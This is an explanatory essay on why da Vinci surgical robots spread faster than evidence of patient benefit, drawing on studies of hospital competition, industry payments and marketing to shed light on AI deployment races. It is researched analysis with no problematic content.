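# What the spread of surgical robots before outcome evidence teaches about AI deployment races

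## What a surgical robot is and how fast it spread

Robot-assisted surgery is keyhole surgery in which the surgeon moves the instruments from a console instead of holding them. For most of its history the term has meant one machine, the da Vinci system, which the Californian company Intuitive Surgical brought to US hospitals in 2000. By 2015 more than half of the American hospitals that treat cancer patients had a surgical robot (Horn, Sacarny and Zhou, 2021, *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*). Nobody had by then published a randomised trial comparing the robot with open surgery for prostate cancer, the field it had changed most.

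People who worry about artificial intelligence describe a similar pattern, in which developers and their customers, each afraid of falling behind, put systems into use before anyone knows how the people affected will fare. This is usually called a deployment race. The surgical episode is older and researchers have documented it well, so we can ask why use of the robot grew faster than outcome evidence, and which of the causes recur with AI. Outcome evidence here means evidence about what happens to patients, as opposed to evidence that the machine works as specified.

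### Three ways to take out a prostate

The prostate is a walnut-sized gland below a man's bladder, around the tube that carries urine out. If cancer has not spread beyond the prostate, surgeons can remove the whole gland in an operation called a prostatectomy. The operation is difficult largely because damage to nearby muscle and nerves can leave a man incontinent or impotent. Many of these cancers grow slowly, so he may live with the effects for decades.

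In open surgery, the surgeon makes one large incision in the lower abdomen and works directly in the wound with hands and instruments. In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon makes several small incisions, passes a camera through one and long, thin instruments through the others, and operates while watching a screen. Patients generally like small incisions, but surgeons found this operation very hard to do through them because the gland lies deep in the pelvis and the instruments are stiff.

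*Diffusion and adoption of the surgical robot in urology* (Shah, Bandari and colleagues, 2021) shows how hard laparoscopic prostatectomy was by comparing it with gallbladder removal. American surgeons first removed a gallbladder laparoscopically in 1988, and four years later they did an estimated 80% of gallbladder removals that way. The first laparoscopic prostatectomy came in 1992, and the first nine took 9.4 hours on average. By 1999 a more practised team had cut the average to 4.5 hours, but few other surgeons took up the operation. Estimates of how many cases a surgeon needed to become competent without the robot ran from 200 to 750. With the robot, about 40 cases were enough to bring the operation under four hours. Competence and speed are different, so the ratio between those numbers means little, but it is believable that the operation was easier to learn with the robot, which made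 keyhole prostatectomy possible for ordinary urologists.

The da Vinci surgical robot's instruments have a jointed wrist. This gives them seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, which is close to what a human hand can do. A standard laparoscopic instrument has four. The surgeon sits at a console, looks at a magnified 3D view of the inside of the patient, and moves two hand controls. Robotic arms at the operating table repeat those movements on a smaller scale, with the surgeon's hand tremor filtered out.

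The word "robot" is misleading because the surgeon controls the da Vinci throughout the operation. The machine doesn't decide what to cut or cut on its own. The clearest example is a 2001 operation in which surgeons in New York used a rival system, the Zeus, to remove the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg. Regulators are only now preparing for autonomous surgery. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is planning a public workshop on how to evaluate systems with autonomous or remote capabilities.

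### From two machines to standard equipment

The original purpose was to operate at a distance. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute began building a remote-surgery prototype in the 1980s, and from 1992 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the work, hoping surgeons could treat soldiers on the battlefield from somewhere safer. Frederic Moll, a surgeon who had already founded and sold two companies, licensed the technology with two partners in 1995 and set up Intuitive. The company focused on the jointed wrist rather than battlefield surgery. Shah and colleagues note that its 1998 registration filing with the US financial regulator did not mention prostatectomy among the machine's possible uses. Surgeons came up with that use themselves, and several groups were reporting robot-assisted prostatectomies by 2000.

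The FDA cleared the da Vinci on 17 July 2000 through the 510(k) route, under which a device must be substantially equivalent to one already on sale and outcome trials are usually not required. Clearance for prostate surgery followed in May 2001. The Zeus, made by Computer Motion, reached the US market the same year. It lacked the da Vinci's wrist, and surgeons took longer with it in a comparison on pigs. Computer Motion and the da Vinci's maker fought over patents, then merged in 2003, and the Zeus disappeared. From then until at least 2015, American hospitals could buy this kind of surgical robot from only one company.

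The United States had two da Vinci systems in 1999 and 42 in 2001, according to *Global strategies for the diffusion of robotic surgery* (Tustumi, Bolm and colleagues, 2025). By 2003 surgeons were using the robot for an estimated 22% of American prostatectomies. Around 2008 minimally invasive prostatectomy, which includes laparoscopic and robot-assisted surgery, overtook open prostatectomy, a change Horn and colleagues attribute to the robot. By 2013 the robot was used in an estimated 85% of prostatectomies.

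The robot's share of prostatectomies grew while the operation was becoming less common. Doctors were increasingly choosing to watch slow-growing prostate cancers instead of removing them, and hospital stays for prostatectomy in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, fell by 32% between 1998 and 2015. Hospitals were buying an expensive machine while its best-known operation was in decline, which hints that they had reasons besides the number of patients who needed surgery.

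### Other countries, other operations

Good counts also exist for England and Germany. *Trends in the diffusion of robotic surgery* (Marcus, Hughes‐Hallett and colleagues, 2017) uses admission records from English National Health Service hospitals, and *Robotic-assisted surgery for prostatectomy* (Kuklinski, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) does the equivalent for Germany. For general surgery, which covers hernias, gallbladders and bowels, the most careful figures are in *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures* (Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick, 2020). They come from 73 Michigan hospitals, where trained nurses read the surgeons' operation reports.

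| Place and operation | Robot's share at start | Robot's share at end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, prostate removal | 22% (2003) | 85% (2013) | Shah and colleagues |
| England, prostate removal | 5.8% (2006–07) | 62.7% (2014–15) | Marcus and colleagues |
| Germany, prostate removal | 3% (2008) | 46% (2018) | Kuklinski and colleagues |
| England, removal of part of a kidney | 0.2% (2006–07) | 27.0% (2014–15) | Marcus and colleagues |
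| England, abdominal removal of the womb | 0% (2006–07) | 1.4% (2014–15) | Marcus and colleagues |
| Michigan, all general surgery | 1.8% (2012) | 15.1% (2018) | Sheetz and colleagues |
| Michigan, groin hernia repair | 0.7% (2012) | 28.8% (2018) | Sheetz and colleagues |
| Michigan, gallbladder removal | 2.5% (2012) | 7.5% (2018) | Sheetz and colleagues |

England started using robots for prostate surgery later than the United States, and keyhole methods overtook open surgery there in 2010–11, about two years after they did in the United States. Once England started, the robot's share of these operations grew at least as fast, by roughly seven percentage points a year, compared with six in the United States and four in Germany. England has a tax-funded health service in which advertising to patients plays a much smaller part than in the United States, which suggests that competition for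 patients is at most one cause among several of the robot's spread. The comparison is rough because English hospitals were adopting a more mature machine and the records leave out private patients.

Robot use varies more between operations than between countries. The same health service used the robot for nearly two thirds of prostatectomies but about one in seventy abdominal hysterectomies. Marcus and colleagues conclude that the machine's high cost might explain the earliest delays but does not fully explain the differences between operations. They speculate that surgeons saw little point in using the robot for shorter and simpler operations, especially where they were already good at laparoscopy.

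Data from Michigan a few years later cast doubt on that guess as a general rule. Many surgeons there already did groin hernia repair, a common operation, laparoscopically, yet the share done with the robot grew about fortyfold in six years. The share of general surgeons who used the robot rose from 8.7% to 35.1%. Sheetz and colleagues also followed 23 hospitals that began robot-assisted general surgery during the study. Laparoscopic surgery's share of operations in those hospitals had been rising by 1.3 percentage points a year before the first robot case, but fell by 0.3 points a year afterwards.

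That last finding matters because the robot's benefit depends on which kind of surgery it replaces. A man who has a robot-assisted prostatectomy instead of an open one at least gets smaller incisions. A patient who would otherwise have had laparoscopic surgery would have had small incisions anyway, so the robot needs some other benefit to justify its cost.

Surgeons performed about 3,153,000 da Vinci operations in 2025, 18% more than in 2024, according to preliminary results from Intuitive (2026). Hospitals worldwide had 9,902 da Vinci systems at the end of 2024, 5,807 of them in the United States. The world total had reached 11,710 by the end of June 2026, according to a later release from Intuitive (2026), and SmartArena's *Intuitive Surgical v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšila tržby o 22 %* (2026) gives 12,094 after the third quarter. The company expects 14 to 15% more da Vinci operations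 in 2026 than in 2025, which would make about 3.6 million. The American market may be nearing saturation. *直覺手術達文西系統美國成長趨緩 祭降價策略擴大市佔* (方, 2026) reports that operations there grew by 10% in the third quarter, the slowest rate since the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Why three million operations a year do not settle the matter

Even with that many patients, it is hard to tell whether the robot helps by comparing patients who had robotic surgery with those who didn't, because the two groups differ in more than the operation.

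Suppose, with invented numbers, that complications follow 5% of operations on fit men and 15% of operations on frail men, and that using the robot makes no difference. If 70% of the men who get the robot are fit, but only 30% of the men who get open surgery are, the complication rate will be 8% with the robot and 12% with open surgery. The robot group's rate is a third lower only because more of its patients were fit.

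Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor, here fitness, affects both which operation a patient gets and how he does afterwards. The real data had at least two such factors. Horn and colleagues found that American hospitals drew younger and healthier prostate cancer patients after acquiring a robot. Those hospitals were also larger and more often teaching hospitals. The divide between hospitals was starker in Germany, where Kuklinski and colleagues estimate that in 2010, 83% of hospitals that did more than 300 prostatectomies a year had a robot, against 1% of those that did fewer than 50. Teams that do the operation more often may well do it better, with or without a robot.

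Researchers can correct for recorded factors, such as age or hospital size, but not for unrecorded ones, such as a surgeon's sense that a certain patient was a bad candidate for the new machine. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning each willing patient to an operation at random. With enough patients, the two groups will be much alike in both recorded and unrecorded factors, so a difference in results too large to be due to chance comes from the treatment. In surgery, the treatment includes the people who carry it out, so a trial of a new technique is partly a trial of how well its surgeons have learned it.

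Trials are slow and expensive, and Tustumi and colleagues, who want robotic surgery to spread further, argue that waiting for them has other drawbacks. They point out that the manufacturer may be selling a newer version of the machine by the time a trial ends, which is a real problem. They also argue that advantages such as a better view, steadier instruments and the surgeon's comfort are hard to measure in trials. This argument seems weaker, at least from the patient's side. If steadier instruments don't measurably improve survival, complications or function, it is hard to say what the patient has gained. The benefit to surgeons is easier to see. In one comparison that Shah and colleagues cite, 23% of surgeons reported neck or back pain after robot-assisted prostatectomy, against 50% after open and 56% after laparoscopic surgery. Such a benefit could drive adoption even if patient outcomes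 don't change.

### Who corresponds to whom

Shah and colleagues explain the robot's spread through the surgeon, the hospital administrator and the patient, who all had to agree to it. These three and the manufacturer each have a rough counterpart in AI.

| In robotic surgery | Part played | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Builds the system and earns money from its use | AI developer |
| Hospital | Acquires the system and lets staff use it | Deploying organisation, such as a company or public agency |
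| Surgeon | Operates the system | User |
| Patient | Lives with the result | Affected public |

The pairs are a hypothesis, and some of them already look strained. A surgeon has years of training and a licence to lose, while the user of an AI system can be anybody, and is often also the person affected. Many AI developers offer their systems directly to the public, without a hospital or similar institution in between. The da Vinci does nothing unless a surgeon moves the controls, but some AI systems carry out long tasks without a person operating them. After 2003 there was only one maker of such robots in the American market, so any race was among the hospitals that bought them, whereas in AI the makers race too.

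The comparison between surgical robots and AI is easiest to test in hospitals that use AI, because the hospital and the patient are the same in both cases. The hardest test is the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

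## Why hospitals bought robots: competition and advertising

Economists call it a medical arms race when hospitals compete for patients by buying expensive technology beyond what benefits those patients. Hospitals are prone to this because they find it hard to compete on price or quality. Insured patients pay little of the price of an operation, so charging less attracts few patients. Patients also can't easily tell which hospital gets the best results, so they, or the doctors who refer them, may go by something visible, such as a new machine. If enough people take the machine as a sign of a good hospital, a hospital gains by owning one even if its results stay the same, and its neighbours then have a reason to buy one too.

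The surgical robot looks like a good candidate for an arms race between hospitals. It cost about $2 million, much less than the heart laboratories studied in earlier research on arms races, so more hospitals could afford one. Horn and colleagues report that a robot-assisted operation cost the hospital 13% more than a laparoscopic one on average, while Medicare paid the same for both. A hospital that used the robot only on existing patients would therefore tend to earn less from them, so buying one made more sense if it attracted new patients.

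### What a robot did to patient numbers

Horn and colleagues tested whether it did, using Medicare hospital records from 1998 to 2015. Of the 2,261 hospitals in their sample, 1,093 bought a robot. They dated the purchases using old snapshots of Intuitive's website and an annual survey of hospitals.

The researchers took the change at hospitals that bought a robot and subtracted the change over the same years at hospitals that had not, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Simply comparing hospitals with and without robots would be misleading because the buyers were larger, with 414 beds on average against 186. Comparing each buyer before and after its purchase would also be misleading because prostate surgery was declining across the country. Difference-in-differences works better when purchases are staggered, as these were, because an event that coincides with one year's purchases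 then distorts the estimate less.

The equation, without the optional control variables, is:

N(h,t) = exp[α(h) + α(t) + β · interim(h,t) + γ · post(h,t)] + ε(h,t)

N is the number of patients at hospital h in year t. The researchers ran the equation once for all men admitted with prostate cancer and once for those who had a prostatectomy. α(h) is a constant for each hospital that accounts for its fixed traits, such as being in a city, and α(t) is a constant for each year that accounts for national trends. The variable "interim" is 1 in the year a hospital gets its robot and 0 otherwise, so that a partial year doesn't distort the result. The variable "post" is 1 in every year after that. Its coefficient, γ, is the number of interest because it measures the lasting effect of having a robot. ε is the part of N that the other terms don't explain.

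The exponential function, exp, makes the effect proportional, so a robot multiplies a hospital's volume by e^γ instead of adding a fixed number of patients. This is sensible when some hospitals see a handful of these men a year and others see dozens. Unlike methods that take the logarithm of the count, this form, a Poisson regression, also works for years in which a hospital had no such patients.

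γ came out at 0.59 for prostate cancer admissions and 0.69 for prostatectomies. Economists read these as 59 and 69 log points. Since e^0.59 is about 1.80 and e^0.69 about 1.99, the increases are about 80% and 99%. A hospital that bought a robot ended up doing roughly twice as many prostatectomies as it would have done otherwise. The effect built up over time, from 17 log points for admissions in the year of purchase to 73 from the third year on.

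These estimates assume that buyers and non-buyers would have grown at the same rate if nobody had bought a robot. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups had followed roughly parallel trends before the purchases. If a hospital hired a well-known urologist in the same year it bought a robot, the estimate would still include any growth due to the urologist. When Horn and colleagues allowed each hospital its own long-run trend, the estimates fell to 36 and 43 log points, or about 43% and 54%. Comparing only early buyers with late ones gave nearly the same figures, perhaps partly because this comparison gives more weight to the first years after a purchase. The doubling may be too high an estimate, but even the lower estimates are large.

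### Patients from rivals and new patients

The extra patients could have come from rival hospitals (business stealing) or from an increase in the total number of people having the treatment (market expansion). To distinguish between the two, Horn and colleagues ran the same equation on 306 regions, within which patients tend to stay for specialist care. They replaced "post" with the share of a region's hospitals, weighted by beds, that had robots.

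The regional total grew, but by a smaller proportion than the hospital's. This suggests that some, but not all, of the hospital's extra patients came from rivals in the same region.

| | Prostate cancer admissions | Prostatectomies |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital gets a robot | +59 log points (80%) | +69 log points (99%) |
| Every hospital in a region gets one | +28 log points (32%) | +34 log points (40%) |

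The regional effects are just under half the size of the hospital effects in log points. A rough check using patient numbers gives a similar result. The average hospital gained 7.6 Medicare prostatectomies a year, and a region has about seven of the hospitals in the sample. If hospitals had taken no patients from each other, a region where every hospital had a robot should have gained around 56 operations a year, but the estimate was about 28. Few regions came close to having a robot in every hospital, so the actual growth in operations was smaller than the figure in the bottom row of the table.

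Horn and colleagues' estimates also imply that a hospital would lose 17 or 18% of its patients if all the others in its region bought robots, although the margin of error includes losses close to zero. An older, cruder analysis by Makarov, Yu and colleagues (2011), *The association between diffusion of the surgical robot and radical prostatectomy rates*, is consistent with this. It found that hospitals that acquired robots gained an average of 29.1 prostatectomies a year, while the others lost 4.8. Regional totals rose by about 190 where four hospitals had acquired robots and fell by 41 where none had.

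Horn and colleagues found that the men whom the robot brought in were an estimated 3.9 years younger than the hospital's other prostatectomy patients and had fewer chronic illnesses. At the regional level, there was no detectable increase among men aged 75 and over. These findings suggest that the growth did not come from hospitals trying to pay for their robots by operating on more men who were likely to die of something else first, for whom prostatectomy does little.

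That rules out the most obvious kind of waste, but it doesn't show that the extra operations were worthwhile, because Medicare's records don't include the stage of the cancer. Some of these younger men may have had tumours that doctors could have monitored instead of removed, and they have longer to live with any side effects.

Business stealing can benefit patients by moving them from worse hospitals to better ones. The hospitals that bought robots were more often large teaching hospitals, which tend to have better results. Horn and colleagues tested whether patients shifted towards such hospitals as robots spread. Their estimates suggested that they did, but were too imprecise to be more than weak evidence. Robots could also make results worse if small hospitals used them to keep patients, leaving each surgeon in the region with less practice.

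### A game with two hospitals

An invented example shows how hospitals can all buy robots and regret it. The number of cases after a purchase is loosely based on the estimates above, and everything else is assumed.

Two similar hospitals serve a town. Each does 100 operations a year at a margin of $4,000 per operation, which earns it $400,000. A robot costs $300,000 a year. If only one hospital buys a robot, it does 199 operations a year and its rival does 60. If both buy one, neither has an advantage over the other, but the robots attract some new patients, so each hospital does 139.

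| | Hospital B has no robot | Hospital B has a robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A has no robot** | A $400,000, B $400,000 | A $240,000, B $496,000 |
| **Hospital A has a robot** | A $496,000, B $240,000 | A $256,000, B $256,000 |

If hospital B has no robot, hospital A makes $496,000 a year by buying one and $400,000 by not buying. If B has one, A makes $256,000 by buying and $240,000 by not buying. A makes more by buying in either case, and the same is true for B. So both buy, and each makes $144,000 a year less than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who warn of a race between AI developers often have something like it in mind.

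The result depends on the price. At $350,000 a year, a hospital whose rival already has a robot would make $206,000 by buying one too, against $240,000 by staying out. Only one hospital buys. More generally, with these numbers:

- Below $156,000 a year, both hospitals buy and both come out ahead, because the new patients cover the cost.
- Between $156,000 and $316,000, both buy and both lose.
- Between $316,000 and $396,000, only one buys.
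- Above $396,000, neither does.

The result also depends on how many patients a hospital loses by holding out. The example assumes 40 out of 100, well above the 17 or 18% that Horn and colleagues' estimates imply. If the hospital without a robot kept 82 patients, and everything else stayed the same, it would gain only 57 cases by following its rival. Those cases would be worth $228,000, less than the robot's $300,000 cost, so the hospital would stay out and there would be no race. But a hospital manager in 2005 had no such estimate and would have had to decide based on how many patients they feared losing.

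An annual cost of $300,000 per robot is roughly realistic. *The diffusion of robotic surgery* (Maynou, Pearson and colleagues, 2022) puts the price of a robot in England at about £1.7 million, plus £140,000 a year for maintenance and £1,000 per patient for disposable instruments. With the purchase price spread over ten years, a robot costs roughly £310,000 a year before the disposables.

The $4,000 margin per operation is more doubtful. *Are Costs of Robot-Assisted Surgery Warranted for Gynecological Procedures?*, a literature review, gives an average extra running cost of about $1,600 per robot-assisted operation across 20 types of surgery. If that cost came out of the margin, a sole buyer would make only $177,600, and no hospital thinking only of money would buy a robot.

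The assumed volume of 100 prostatectomies a year is also doubtful. The hospitals that bought robots in Horn and colleagues' sample averaged about 16 a year on Medicare patients. That figure leaves out younger men and men in Medicare's private plans, but many hospitals probably still couldn't have paid for a robot with prostate surgery alone. They needed to use it for other operations too, or they had reasons for buying it that this kind of calculation doesn't include. Maynou and colleagues found that as English hospitals used the robot more for prostate surgery, they also used it more for other abdominal surgery.

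### Did competition really cause the purchases?

Li, Gail and colleagues, in *Are hospitals "keeping up with the Joneses"?*, tested more directly whether hospitals bought robots because of rivals, which evidence that robots attracted patients does not establish. They followed 554 hospitals in seven American states from 2001 to 2008, by which time 134 had a robot. A hospital's odds of getting one were 1.71 times as high if its nearest neighbour already had one, after adjusting for size, surgical volume, teaching status and urban location. For a hospital with a 10% chance of buying, that would mean a rise to about 16%. Barbash, Friedman and colleagues (2014), in *Factors associated with adoption of robotic surgical technology in US hospitals*, used data from 2005 to 2009 and also found that the more of the other hospitals in an area had robots, the more likely a hospital was to get one.

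However, neighbouring hospitals resemble each other. Two in the same prosperous suburb may buy robots because both have well-off patients or because the same sales representative visits both, rather than to compete. The range of error in Li and colleagues' estimate is also wide, from 1.07 to 2.72, so the effect could be quite small.

Wright, Tergas and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of regional hospital competition and hospital financial status*, studied 221,637 patients who had one of five operations at 1,370 American hospitals in 2010 and 2011. They measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each hospital's percentage share of the market. A market with one hospital scores 10,000 and a market split equally among ten hospitals scores 1,000, so a low score means strong competition.

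For all five operations, surgeons used the robot more where competition was stronger. A man having his prostate removed was 2.64 times as likely to have robotic surgery in a highly competitive market as in an uncompetitive one. For hysterectomies, the ratio was 5.30. A hospital's profitability was linked to robot use for only one of the five operations, so spare cash doesn't seem to have been the main reason for using robots.

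Wright and colleagues then limited the comparison to hospitals that had already done robot-assisted surgery, and the link with competition disappeared. This suggests that competition affects whether a hospital gets a robot, but that surgeons then use it about as much whether or not the hospital has strong rivals. That makes financial sense, because the hospital has already paid for the robot and each further operation costs it only the extra instruments and time. If so, competition could do harm only through the decision to buy, which came before anyone at the hospital had used the robot on a patient.

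The American evidence is mixed. *Hospital robotic use for colorectal cancer care*, a study of 159 Florida hospitals from 2013 to 2015, found no link between competition and robotic surgery for bowel cancer, but did find one with local income. Timing may explain this, because many hospitals had already bought their robots by then, and competition should matter less after the purchase if it works mainly by prompting hospitals to buy. But the Florida result also strengthens the suspicion that some of the apparent effect of competition in other studies is due to local wealth.

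### Japan, Germany and England

If competition alone explains why hospitals bought robots, hospitals with weaker reasons to compete should have bought fewer. Three countries that pay for care differently provide a partial test.

Japan's social health insurance has covered robot-assisted prostatectomy since 2012. *Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan* (Funada, Kamei and colleagues, 2026) used a difference-in-differences design to study 288 hospitals from 2016 to 2023. Of these, 189 already had a robot in 2016, 77 got one during the study and 22 never did. Getting a robot added 17.4 prostatectomies a year, with a margin of error from 10.7 to 24.1. That is an increase of roughly half for the new adopters, which had been doing about 34 a year, and it is close to the more cautious American estimates.

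Funada and colleagues couldn't tell whether these patients came from other hospitals, because they had no data on whole regions. Hospitals that never got a robot went from 34.4 prostatectomies a year to 39.3 over the period, but that doesn't rule out their having lost patients to hospitals with robots. There were only 22 of them, and many may not have been competing for the same patients, because they were less often in the most populous prefectures, where most of the new robots went. An earlier Japanese study that Funada and colleagues cite found that hospitals without robots went longer between prostatectomies once a nearby hospital could offer robotic surgery. The size of the Japanese effect is also uncertain, and an alternative statistical method put it at between 4 and 11 extra operations a year.

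The German figures suggest more that hospitals took patients from each other. Kuklinski and colleagues estimate that getting a robot raised a hospital's prostatectomies by 82% between 2006 and 2018, while the national total stayed roughly stable. For hospitals that started with 50 or fewer a year, the estimated increase was 178%. Most of these extra patients must have come from other hospitals, unless the national total would have dropped sharply without the robots. The researchers warn that the 82% is probably somewhat too high, because a hospital that buys a robot is often expanding its urology department anyway and may appoint a new head at the same time.

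They also used records of 4,614 men who had prostatectomies in 2015 to estimate how much longer a man would travel for each feature of a hospital. Men would travel an extra 7.3 minutes, or 22% of the average journey, for a hospital with a robot, and an extra 4.5 minutes for one certified as a prostate cancer centre. A hospital's rate of repeat operations, one of the few direct measures of how well the surgery had gone, made no detectable difference.

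Patients could find out whether a hospital had a robot, but they couldn't choose by repeat-operation rates, which weren't public in 2015. Their choices therefore don't show that they cared more about machines than about results. An arms race can happen when patients can compare hospitals' equipment but not their results. This suggests that publishing results might weaken one, though the German data can't show whether patients would have used the figures.

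Competition explains robot adoption least well in England. In the National Health Service (NHS), a hospital's board must approve the business case for a robot, and the local body that pays for care must agree to it. Surgeons still used robots for 88% of prostatectomies by 2018, according to Maynou and colleagues. Among the factors they tested, a wealthier local population and more urologists on the staff stood out as predictors of earlier adoption. Each additional urologist was associated with a 52% higher rate of adoption. Hospitals with a robot had an average of 3.5 urologists in the year they bought it, compared with 1.3 at the others.

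Maynou and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger group of urologists has more bargaining power within the hospital. Demand may also be part of the explanation, because hospitals with more urologists do more prostate surgery and so have more use for the robot. But it can't be the only reason, since only 29 of the 53 English hospitals with robots ever reached 150 robotic prostatectomies a year, the minimum that the NHS's advisory body on treatments recommends. The model includes no measure of competition, so it can't show how much rivalry between hospitals contributed.

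### Surgeons as buyers

Surgeons had their own reasons to want the robot, which was easier on their backs and let more of them perform keyhole prostatectomy. A hospital that refused to buy one might also lose surgeons to a hospital that had one. In *Growth Strategy in Health Systems* (2023), a sales brochure for hospital managers, Intuitive asks how hospitals in large cities can "attract and retain top surgeons". Competition for staff can therefore produce an arms race even where competition for patients is weak. This might explain part of what happened in England, although nobody seems to have tested it.

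Intuitive also pays surgeons. *Receipt of Industry Payments and Surgeons' Adoption of Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Loh, Norton and colleagues, 2026) linked Medicare records for 20,313 American general surgeons to a public register of payments by medical companies. Intuitive's payments to physicians rose from about $10 million in 2013 to $42 million in 2021, and 29% of the surgeons in the study received something. Among those surgeons, the robot's share of four common types of operation rose from 0.8% before the first payment to 11.6% afterwards, while among comparable surgeons who received nothing it rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. After adjustment, the difference between the two increases was 9.9 percentage points.

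Surgeons who received more money also changed more. Those who got $500 or less rose from 1.5% to 3.7%, and those who got over $10,000 rose from 0.4% to 17.0%.

Most of the payments were for training and education, which surgeons who have already decided to use the robot would naturally get from its manufacturer. The payments may therefore follow from that decision instead of causing it. Loh and colleagues point out that training costs alone wouldn't explain why surgeons who received more money used the robot more, but keen users are also the people a company would hire as instructors and consultants. The researchers also couldn't see which hospitals owned a robot. When a hospital buys one, its surgeons get both the training payments and the chance to use the machine, so the purchase could explain some of the link between payments and use. The study shows that the company and its surgeons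 were closely tied, but it doesn't establish how much the payments themselves affected robot use.

### What hospitals told patients

Insurance Journal's *Marketing, Not Medicine, Boosts Robotic Surgery* (2013) reported that doctors, hospitals and Intuitive were advertising robotic surgery on websites, YouTube, billboards, radio and television.

Hospital websites are the best-studied part of this advertising. *Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites* (Jin, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2011) examined the websites of 400 randomly chosen American hospitals in June 2010. Of these hospitals, 41% described robotic surgery, and more than a third of those did so on their homepage. Among the hospitals that described it, 86% claimed it was clinically superior, 32% claimed it controlled cancer better, and none mentioned any risks.

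According to Live Science's *Despite Claims, No Evidence that Robotic Surgery Is Better Than Traditional*, 85% of the sites promised less pain, 86% a shorter recovery, 80% less scarring and 78% less blood loss. Whether these promises are true depends on what robotic surgery is being compared with, and only 2% of hospitals specified the comparison. The claim of less scarring is fair when the alternative is open surgery, but much harder to defend when it is laparoscopic surgery.

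Much of this material came from the manufacturer. Jin and colleagues found stock images or text from Intuitive on 73% of the sites that described robotic surgery. Martin Makary, a surgeon who worked on the study, told Live Science that the company gave hospital marketing departments a DVD of content ready for their websites. He told CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, that "people tend to view this as the doctor's voice". Readers would probably discount a manufacturer's praise of its own product, but they have less reason to when it appears under their local hospital's name.

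Gynaecology websites were a little better. In *The commercialization of robotic surgery*, Schiavone, Kuo and colleagues (2012) examined the websites of 432 hospitals with more than 200 beds, 192 of which promoted robotic gynaecological surgery. Nearly half of those 192 sites included some comparison, but only 3.7% discussed cost and 1.6% discussed complications. The manufacturer's images appeared on 64% and its text on 24%. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 41% of the sites described robotic surgery as "overall better" and 26% described it as the most effective approach.

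Intuitive still supplies such material. Its *Building Awareness of Your da Vinci Program* is an 18-page guide to promoting the robot to patients and referring physicians. Its *Celebrating the Milestones and Value of da Vinci Surgery* contains sample announcements in which a hospital can fill in its own name and numbers. In one, the hospital says that it has shortened patients' stays by "[X%]" compared with laparoscopic surgery, and that its data continue to prove it is at the forefront of advanced care. A hospital would presumably use the text only if it had a suitable number. But confounding can easily distort a comparison of average stays at a single hospital if it isn't adjusted for which patients got which operation.

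Intuitive Surgical marketed the da Vinci to hospitals as a competitive advantage. The Gray Sheet's early report *Intuitive Surgical Aims da Vinci System At Hospitals In Mid-Sized Markets* describes a plan to promote the robot as a way for hospitals to set themselves apart from competing facilities. The 2023 brochure for managers includes the question "How can I increase my market share?" and offers the da Vinci as part of the answer. But the hospitals in a town can't all increase their share. In the two-hospital game, the manufacturer does best when both hospitals buy a robot, even though the hospitals would be better off if neither did.

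### Whether patients listened

Intuitive understood early on that patients could drive sales. In Stanford eCorner's *Patient Adoption Curve* (2005), Lonnie Smith, then the company's chief executive, said that demand came from word of mouth, the internet and hospitals' webcasts of operations. Smith thought this worked best for conditions that leave patients time to look into their options, and named prostate cancer as the outstanding example. A man with a slow-growing tumour can spend weeks reading about surgeons.

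Intuitive also advertised directly to the public, as Medical Product Outsourcing's *The davinci code robot strategy* describes, and it still does. In July 2026 it announced a campaign with Deion Sanders, a famous American football coach, to make patients more aware of their surgical options, including the da Vinci (Intuitive, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that the advertising worked. The American Marketing Association's *Are You Willing to Let Robots Operate on You* (2023) summarises research which found that patients responded to television advertisements for robotic surgery. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, responded more than others, and the response also depended on the advertisement's content. Patients may not have understood what was being advertised, though. Kuklinski and colleagues cite a survey in which most people associated hospitals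 that had a robot with better care, but few knew much about robotic surgery.

Other evidence for the effect of advertising is weaker than it looks. Harvard Health's *Hospitals mislead patients about robotic surgery* reports that American prostatectomies rose by nearly 50% between 2005 and 2008, even though fewer men were getting prostate cancer, and infers that the marketing was working. The timing fits, but surgeons were also learning the new operation and hospitals were buying machines in those years, and either could have caused the rise.

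It is also unclear how much patients' preferences mattered. *Trends in Use of Robotic Surgery for Privately Insured Patients and Medicare Fee-for-Service Beneficiaries* compares younger Americans insured through an employer with older ones on Medicare, and finds that robotic general surgery spread at a similar pace in both groups. The study concludes that differences in what patients want, or in what insurers pay, don't seem to explain adoption. This is only modest evidence against patient demand, since both groups use the same hospitals and surgeons. If a hospital buys a robot because younger patients want it, older patients will have operations with it too. Demand may also matter less for a hernia than for prostate cancer, where men have the time and motive to shop around.

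Some of the demand could have been sensible even without better medical results. *Assessment of Out-of-Pocket Costs for Robotic Cancer Surgery in US Adults* finds that patients paid significantly less out of pocket when the surgeon used a robot. Patients may have heard this from doctors or earlier patients, though they can't have learned it from billboards.

### The case for the advertisements

Intuitive says in its *Ethical Marketing Disclosure* that its marketing aims to "provide information to inform health decisions and customer choices". The claim is self-interested, but it has some merit. In 2003 most American men who had their prostates removed still had open surgery, and a man whose urologist did only open surgery might never have heard of an alternative. He could learn from an advertisement or a webcast that an operation with smaller incisions existed and which hospital offered it.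 Horn and colleagues found that the robot attracted younger and healthier men, which is at least compatible with marketing having informed patients. Some of these men may have wanted surgery all along but been put off by the large incision.

One critic partly defended the hospitals. Jason Wright, a gynaecological surgeon who worked on the studies of gynaecology websites and hospital competition, told American Medical News (2012) that "most of what hospitals are saying are not outright lies". He said that patients might not get the full picture, and that they should get the rest from their doctor when they discuss the pros and cons before consenting to surgery.

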